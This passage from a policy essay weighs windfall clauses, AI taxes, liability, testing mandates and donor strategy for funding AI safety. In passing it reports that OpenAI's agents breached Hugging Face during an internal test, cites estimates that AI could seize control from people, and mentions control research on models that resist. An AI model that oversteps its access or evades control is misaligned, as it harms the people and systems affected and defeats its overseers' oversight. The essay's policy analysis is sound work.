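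| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's main example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

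At today's world output of roughly $100 trillion, a company would have to make more than $100 billion a year in profit before it owed anything. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had even that much annual revenue in mid-2026. Companies might sign partly because the promise would please employees and politicians, and they would probably never have to pay.

The payments depend on profit, not on how dangerous a company's models are, so the clause gives developers no reason to be safer. O'Keefe and colleagues intended the money for the common good, including help for people who lose their jobs to AI. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI both helped fund the research. If a developer had signed and then earned trillions, Open Philanthropy's grant would look like one of the best investments in the history of philanthropy, but it would have done very little to prevent a catastrophe.

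### Taxes and safety credits

A tax could make developers pay every year without waiting for an accident or a windfall. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes corrective taxes on unsafe AI, with surcharges and the loss of other tax benefits for companies that endanger the public. It also proposes one tax credit for safety research and another for consumers who buy safety-certified AI products.

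A corrective tax has to vary with the danger. A flat tax on computing power would make AI more expensive, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. A flat tax is hardly a problem with cigarettes, because every pack is harmful and the aim is to sell fewer of them. Most uses of AI are harmless or helpful, so a tax that only reduced the use of AI would do a lot of damage for each disaster it prevented. A tax based on safety test results would be much better, but somebody would have to run the tests.

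Safety credits reverse the polluter-pays principle, since taxpayers cover part of the developer's costs. Suppose a 20 percent credit leads a developer to raise its annual spending on safety research from $900 million to $1 billion. The government gives up $200 million to get $100 million of extra research. A credit that applied only to spending above the previous level would cost $20 million for the same result.

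There is still a reasonable case for a subsidy. Weil acknowledges that liability won't lead companies to do enough safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others. But it is hard to decide which research should qualify. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes a better product, and developers would have an incentive to label ordinary product work as safety. Arbel calls this "safety-washing". He wants the tax authorities to demand detailed records and compare them with industry benchmarks, which would probably catch the most obvious cases.

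### Why testing may work better than a bill

Even a developer rich enough to pay for any harm might take too much risk because it is too optimistic. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows this with an economic model of one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer either releases its AI to everyone or tests it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how much harm the AI does to other people. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release the AI or withdraw it.

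The three economists assume that the developer expects less harm than the public does, and that the regulator can't see exactly how optimistic the developer is. Charging the developer for the actual damage would lead it to make the right choices if everyone had the same expectations, but this doesn't work when the developer is more optimistic than the public.

Suppose a new model would earn $50 million. The public expects it to do $100 million of damage, but the developer expects only $20 million. Even if the developer has to pay for all the damage, it expects a $30 million profit, so it releases the model. Charging the developer $100 million in advance, based on the public's estimate, would stop the release.

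Charging in advance works less well for the testing stage. An optimistic developer tends to test on too many people, and the tax that would correct this depends on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asked, the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of the test, then approve the AI or order its withdrawal depending on the results. Because this policy doesn't rely on payment, it also works if the developer can't pay for large damages.

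The result depends on some generous assumptions about the regulator. The model treats the public's view of the risk as correct and assumes the regulator shares it, so a regulator that was too fearful or too friendly to the industry would make mistakes. The model also has no competing developers and assumes that withdrawing an AI stops the harm, which isn't true if the AI's weights (the numbers that make it work) are already public.

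It also assumes that harm comes from people using the product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so approval before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

The assumption that developers are optimists is also questionable. According to Friedman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. But someone who thinks AI is dangerous in general can still be too confident about his own company's model.

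### Who would pay for the tests

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed a proposed framework that would require the US government's AI testing center to evaluate frontier models before release. The center couldn't block a model, and developers could release their models if the center missed its deadline. If the center were understaffed, it would miss deadlines and the requirement would have little effect.

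A user fee like the FDA's on tobacco companies could pay for that staff. If the center needed $300 million a year and split the bill in proportion to AI revenue, a developer with 40 percent of the industry's revenue would pay $120 million, or 0.3 percent of OpenAI's July run rate. The total should rise as developers release more models and the tests become harder. A fee based only on revenue gives companies no reason to be safer, but the center could charge more for riskier models, using something like Friedman's formula.

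AI developers currently choose and pay their own inspectors. On December 3, 2026, the White House met with six companies that had signed its AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to have an outside auditor and an in-house team checking the safety of its models by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

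Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord isn't binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering turning it into regulation. Regulation would make it harder for a company to drop out, but the auditors would still depend on the companies they inspect unless the government collected the money and assigned the auditors itself.

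Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for considerably more, though he opposes a complete pause. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the main requirements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block both public releases and internal training or use.
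- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model might have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models.

Amodei also wants a law to moderate how fast AI advances across the industry. These rules would cover internal work, so they could apply to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Waiting may cost developers much more than the tests do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also reports that when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost the company about $750 million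 in sales at its August run rate. The delay also gives rivals six weeks to catch up, unless the law makes them wait too.

### Objections

Nobody knows p, and a charge based on an estimate of p will be wrong by the same factor as the estimate. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, who gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. That is 5,000 times the figure in the example above, though the example covers only one company for one year. Regulators may also learn of AI's effects too late. Amodei has written that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until they are difficult to manage.

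A rough charge can still be better than none. If a court underestimated p by a factor of ten, near-miss damages would cost the developer an expected $10 million a year, still more than the $4 million it faces without them. But if the yearly risk were about 5 percent, the expected harm would be about $500 billion, more than the company owns, and it would make more sense to stop the company than to charge it. An advantage of testing and approval is that the regulator only has to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

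Some developers might move to a country with weaker rules. Weil replies that they could still be liable wherever their models hurt people, but admits that a court can't easily collect from a company with no assets in the country where it sits. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A government can also make payment a condition of selling to its citizens, as the FDA does with tobacco importers. That would work on any company that wants American customers, but not on a foreign government or a developer that gives its model away. For China, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

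Strict liability can seem unfair to a developer that did everything experts recommended. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants to keep liability based on fault, so that a company pays when it fails to take reasonable care. He adds that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits and that liability alone isn't enough. Weil answers the fairness objection by arguing that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still expose the public to serious danger. It seems fairer to make the company that chose to take that risk pay for the harm than to leave the loss with the people it hurt.

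Strict liability could also stop developers from releasing models whose benefits exceed their harms. Weil argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm. But some of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion in profit before liability, bring $5 billion in benefits to others and do $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $4 billion, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and wouldn't release the model. Governments could address this with prizes or subsidies for especially useful models. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, since few products could bring enough benefits to justify a serious chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

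Finally, rules that burden every developer may give large developers an advantage over small ones. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing addresses this by exempting small companies. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These limits could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

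Exempting small companies would be especially risky because they have the least to lose in court. If a start-up with $100 million and a developer with $400 billion both risk a $10 trillion disaster, the start-up stands to lose one four-thousandth as much. Requiring both to buy insurance would hurt the start-up more, and could well put it out of business. If its model really is that dangerous, that effect is a reason to require the insurance.

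## Dividing AI safety money between doing the work and making developers pay

A donor with $20 million can spend it on AI safety research or on a campaign to make developers pay for much more research. The campaign might raise over a hundred times its cost, or nothing. To compare the two, the donor has to estimate the campaign's chances of success and what would happen to the money it raised.

### A formula for the comparison

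One way to compare them is to measure the campaign's results in direct-grant dollars. A result is worth $1 million on this scale if a donor would have to give $1 million directly to safety work to achieve as much. The campaign's value is then:

value = Δp × d × (C × s × e + B)

Suppose the campaign is for a levy on AI developers. All the figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
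|---|---|---|
| Δp | How much the campaign raises the chance of success | To be found |
| d | Discount for delay and for the risk that a later government reverses the law | 0.6 |
| C | Money moved from developers | $2.5 billion |
| s | Share of that money spent on safety | 0.5 |
| e | Good done by each of those dollars, compared with a donor's dollar | 0.5 |
| B | Value of changes in how developers behave | $0 |

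If the levy passes, its safety spending is worth $625 million ($2.5 billion × 0.5 × 0.5), or $375 million after the discount. The campaign therefore breaks even if it raises the levy's chances of passing by about 5 percentage points ($20 million ÷ $375 million).

The share spent on safety could easily be much lower. If it were 3 percent, roughly the share of tobacco settlement money spent on prevention, the levy would be worth only $22.5 million after the discount. The campaign would then have to raise the chance of success by about 89 percentage points, which hardly any campaign could do.

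The figure for e may also be too high. According to The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI policy, three people at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025. At that pace, it would take 27 people to give away the levy's $1.25 billion for safety in a year. A new government office under pressure to spend that much would probably fund some weak projects.

If little of the money goes to safety, the case for the campaign depends on B, as it did for cigarettes, where most of the benefit came from higher prices. An AI levy would raise prices too little to have the same effect. If developers paid the $2.5 billion in one year, it would equal about 2.4 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate in the summer of 2026. Passing it all on to customers would add about 50 cents to a $20 subscription, and people would use AI about as much as before. B is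 large only if the law also changes how developers build and test their models, for example by charging more for riskier ones.

Such changes are hard to value in dollars, but one set of estimates suggests they could be worth a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated about a 45 percent chance that AI systems seize control from people if companies carry on roughly as they do now. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he put the chance at 7 percent and later at 19 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

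If a law achieved a twentieth of the later, smaller reduction, or 1.3 percentage points, and $1 billion of direct grants cut the risk by half a point, B would be $2.6 billion. The campaign would then break even at a Δp of about 1.3 points, even if only 3 percent of the levy went to safety. If direct grants were ten times as effective, B would be $260 million and the campaign would need a Δp of about 11 points to break even. Greenblatt's figures are one expert's guesses, and the value of direct grants is just as uncertain, so a donor should try several values before trusting the answer.

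### How much a campaign changes the odds

Donors can easily overestimate Δp, because a law that passes might have passed without their help. If a levy has a 30 percent chance of passing without the campaign and a 34 percent chance with it, Δp is 4 points and the campaign in the first example loses money.

Polls show broad support for AI safety rules, but people may not vote on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In a Yale poll that The Counterfactual cites, however, AI scored 24 percent, near the bottom of 30 issues, while the cost of living scored 84 percent.

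According to the newsletter, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, a leading safety group, spent $310,000. Because safety groups spend so little, a $20 million campaign could make a real difference, though its budget would still be less than a fifth of the industry's.

Political spending has diminishing returns. Alex Bores lost his primary despite heavy spending on his behalf. Leicht thinks political money does the most good when it helps politicians find a message on AI safety that suits their voters, and that after that it mostly pays for ordinary election fights. If the first $20 million raises a levy's chances from 10 to 20 percent and the next $20 million raises them only to 24 percent, a donor should spend only the first $20 million.

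### How AI differs from cigarettes and oil

The first smoker sued in 1954, 44 years before the Master Settlement Agreement. AI safety donors may have much less time. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, Dickens's review for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites forecasts of a 25 to 75 percent chance that AI will radically transform society within five to ten years. Money that arrives after that may come too late to help. The table shows what happens to the levy example if the money loses 10 percent of its value with each year of delay and no later government repeals the law.

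| Years until the levy pays | d | Δp needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 5 points |
| 10 | 0.35 | 9 points |
| 20 | 0.12 | 26 points |
| 44 | 0.01 | Impossible, since even certain success would be worth only $6 million |

So far, governments have moved faster on AI than they did on tobacco. California sued OpenAI four months after its agents breached Hugging Face. But reaching trial can take much longer than filing a suit. Boulder's climate suit still hasn't gone to trial after more than eight years.

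Some research also can't be rushed when money arrives late, because new researchers need years of training and some experiments can't start until others have finished. A dollar now may therefore do more than several dollars from a levy in 2031. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when to spend money on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, and concludes that donors should probably be spending more now. One reader questioned why the heaviest spending in the model begins after AGI's most likely arrival date, since the spending is meant to prepare for it.

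Short timelines also weaken the case for slow research. Dickens argues that if experts need 10 to 20 years of study to agree on AI policy, they will probably agree too late. Donors should therefore check how long a research project will take before they treat it as urgent.

Automation could make money that arrives late more useful. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two or three years, much of it on AI systems that do safety work. If such systems work, a lab could turn a levy payment into research almost immediately by buying more computing power. But human researchers would first have to learn which of the systems' work they can trust.

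Another difference is that AI developers already pay for a good deal of safety research, partly because it improves their products. A levy could replace some of this spending. Suppose the levy pays for $1.25 billion of safety work and developers cut their own safety spending by $500 million. Only $750 million would be new, and the campaign would need about 9 points to break even. Direct grants have the same problem when they pay for research a developer would have funded anyway.

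A campaign is more attractive when there are few companies to target. Callahan and Mankin's climate study covered 111 companies, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a single law or settlement could change how most frontier AI is built. An American rule could still miss foreign developers and models that are already public.

Many future AI safety donors will owe their fortunes to AI, whereas Michael Bloomberg didn't make his from cigarettes. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November listing, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Sataua (2026),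 in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. Much of the money may also go to causes other than AI safety.

The conflict of interest is much worse for campaigns for strict rules than for campaigns for a levy. At the listing price, the pledged shares are about 7.5 percent of Anthropic. If a levy cost the company $1 billion, the pledged shares would lose about $75 million in value, or 3 percent of the $2.5 billion raised. If strict rules slowed the company enough to cut its share price by a fifth, they would lose $22 billion. Donors who hold AI shares therefore have little financial reason to oppose a levy, but a strong one to oppose the rules that could make B large.

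### Should donors hire more advocates?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, counted about 202 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in American AI governance. He thinks the field needs more advocates than researchers, because a policy paper achieves nothing until somebody persuades a lawmaker to act on it. His group had trouble raising money from AI safety donors, so he had a personal stake in the question.

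A simple model shows why the ratio might matter. Suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1 percent more effective:

influence = advocates × (1 + 0.01 × researchers)

With 56 advocates and 202 researchers, influence is 56 × 3.02, or about 169. The same 258 people would have the most influence, about 320, if 179 were advocates and 79 were researchers. In this model, advocates make up at least half of the best team, however useful the research is. But the model assumes that the 179th advocate does as much good as the first, and that advocates have good policies ready to promote.

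Green-Lowe's count also leaves out people who work on technical alignment, so it doesn't show that alignment research gets too much money. It does support turning policy researchers into advocates. His definition of advocacy in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* covers most cost-shifting grants, because it includes winning court cases and changing voluntary industry standards as well as passing laws.

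CeSIA's head wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and only 12 with civil society groups. It also reports that just one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". A reader who had an AI model search for the idea instead of the word found that 108 submissions, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or something similar, so officials do hear about the danger, but not often.

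Leicht makes the best case against a big push for advocacy. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that a mass movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policies keep changing. A movement that had called for a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would have an unworkable demand by now. Its members might also care more about jobs or the environment and steer the movement toward those issues.

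He also worries that paid organizing could spoil support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If AI safety donors had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake.

These are good reasons not to fund a mass movement, but weaker reasons not to hire lawyers and policy staff. Leicht himself recommends narrow groups such as the youth-led Encode. A levy is also a simple demand that can stay the same as models change, so it suits a public campaign better than a technical limit on training. Dickens found that peaceful protests increased public support, though some evidence suggests that violent ones backfire.

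Advocates also need to ask for something precise. The judge found New Mexico's proposed standards for Meta's algorithms too vague, for example. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and AI governance, warns that badly designed rules could fail to make AI safe. The cost of a campaign therefore includes some policy research, especially research that turns a general aim into a rule a court can enforce.

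### Should donors pay for alignment research while policy is stuck?

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) argued for more alignment research at a time when strict AI laws seemed unlikely to pass. He proposed a Global Alignment Fund, to which 11 countries would contribute an amount equal to 1 percent of their governments' spending on research and development. He estimated that this would raise global spending on alignment research almost tenfold, from less than $400 million a year. Taxpayers would pay rather than developers, but Fox thought politicians would agree to the fund much more easily than to regulation.

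He also pointed out that if governments spent billions on alignment and made no progress, they would at least learn that the problem was very hard, which might persuade them to restrict the most capable systems.

There is useful research to pay for. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 52 of 53 specialists scored at least one line of research on AI reliability and security 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. Specialists are likely to think well of their own field's prospects, but such broad agreement makes it hard to argue that the useful projects have run out.

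The best reply to Fox is that policy is no longer so stalled. He proposed the fund as something to do until a "wake-up moment", perhaps a serious accident, which he expected within one to three years. Sixteen months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and 12 states have now sued OpenAI. Politicians therefore have more reason to act, and research money is less scarce. Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than four times his estimate for all alignment research, though only part of it goes to alignment.

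### Does safety research help if no law requires it?

The Counterfactual calls technical safety advances "effectively optional" unless legislation makes developers use them. Dickens estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research does. If he is right, another research grant may add to the methods that companies aren't using.

CeSIA's head cites ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, which gave Anthropic the top score for risk management in 2024, at just 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59 percent, so even Anthropic could have gained 24 points by copying its rivals, with no new research. The remaining 41 points required practices that no developer had adopted yet, and some of those may well need research.

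Some research backed by Coefficient Giving has spread without a law requiring it. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, which tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, which helps evaluators look for biological risks. Evaluators now use both on new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also taken up Redwood's work on keeping models under control even if they try to resist.

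Coefficient picked these examples to attract other donors, so they are probably among its best. They are also fairly cheap for a developer to accept, since running another test costs much less than canceling a release because of the result. Anthropic's six-week training delay, however, shows that a company will sometimes accept a larger cost voluntarily.

Donors can expect developers to adopt safety research that is cheap to apply or improves their products. If a safety measure would delay a model or make it less useful, a donor should budget for making it mandatory as well as for developing it. For example, a donor might spend $5 million on a better way to contain AI agents and $2 million on drafting a standard, explaining it to regulators and preparing experts to defend it in court.

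### Who should pay for what

Most AI safety work fits into one of three groups, though some of it belongs in more than one.

| Group | Examples | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Work that developers could be made to fund | Safety tests, computer security, incident reporting, a public testing center | Developers, through legal duties, levies and user fees |
| Work that must stay independent of developers | Lawyers for whistleblowers, expert witnesses, watchdogs, campaigns for stricter rules | Donors with no large stake in a developer |
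| Work that can't wait | Slow research, training for new researchers, draft rules | Donors now, with developers taking over some of the cost later |

Donors should be reluctant to keep paying for tests of a developer's own models, since these tests are an ordinary cost of selling a risky product. A grant can still be useful for inventing a test or showing that an outside group can run it safely. Once a test works, the donor could announce an end date for the grant and help a regulator design a developer fee to replace it. Otherwise the grant may become a permanent subsidy.

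A watchdog's independence depends more on who controls its money than on where the money came from. Truth Initiative, for example, used cigarette companies' money to criticize them. A watchdog that relies on yearly gifts from a developer's founders is less independent, even if the founders never interfere.

Critics will look for such ties. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI. A lawmaker may ignore a warning if they suspect a rival company is behind it. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can let such a group accept roughly one more dollar from Coefficient's main funding partner.

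Donors whose money comes from AI shares can still help a lot with urgent work. They could pay for research and training while other donors pay for lawsuits and watchdogs, and they could put money for legal work into a fund whose trustees they don't appoint and can't remove. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, so foundations with cash will have to cover urgent work until then.

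Donors could fund campaigns without cutting research much. Ten $20 million campaigns would cost $200 million, about 11 percent of expected AI safety giving in 2026. But if all ten depended on the same bill passing, they would mostly succeed or fail together. A donor could spread the risk by supporting, for example, a federal user fee, a state testing law and a lawsuit about unsafe tests.

### Evidence that would move the money

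A levy's wording is the easiest thing to check. If a bill reserves half the revenue for safety work and has an independent body distribute that money, a campaign for the bill deserves more money from donors. If the revenue would go into the general budget, donors should support the bill only if it also makes developers behave more safely.

The outside audits that six companies promised the White House by December 31, 2026 could help settle the dispute over research. If the auditors find that developers already use most of the known safety measures, new research is probably worth more than another campaign to require them. If they find that developers aren't using cheap measures, money should move toward rules and enforcement. Donors may need to pay somebody to push for publication, because companies have little reason to release an embarrassing audit.

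Before paying for a five-year research project, a donor could ask the researchers what they expect to know after one year and whether more money would speed up the work. If tripling the budget would finish the project in two years, a levy might pay for it later. If it would still take five years, the donor should either fund it now or decide that the results would come too late.

The amount of money that must be set aside for independent work depends on what the new AI donors fund. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations lined up with those of a direct competitor, so staff don't always give in their employer's interest. If employees fund watchdogs and lawsuits against their own companies, other donors can worry less about a shortage of money for such work. If they fund only research, the shortage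 will grow as their share of AI safety money rises.

Measuring how much advocacy changes lawmakers' minds is harder. A donor could brief a random half of a group of legislators and compare their later votes with those of the rest. CeSIA's head cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. Reliably detecting an effect that size would require roughly 2,450 people in each half, and Congress has only 535 members. The roughly 7,400 state legislators would be enough, and their votes matter too, since states have passed the strictest American AI laws so far.
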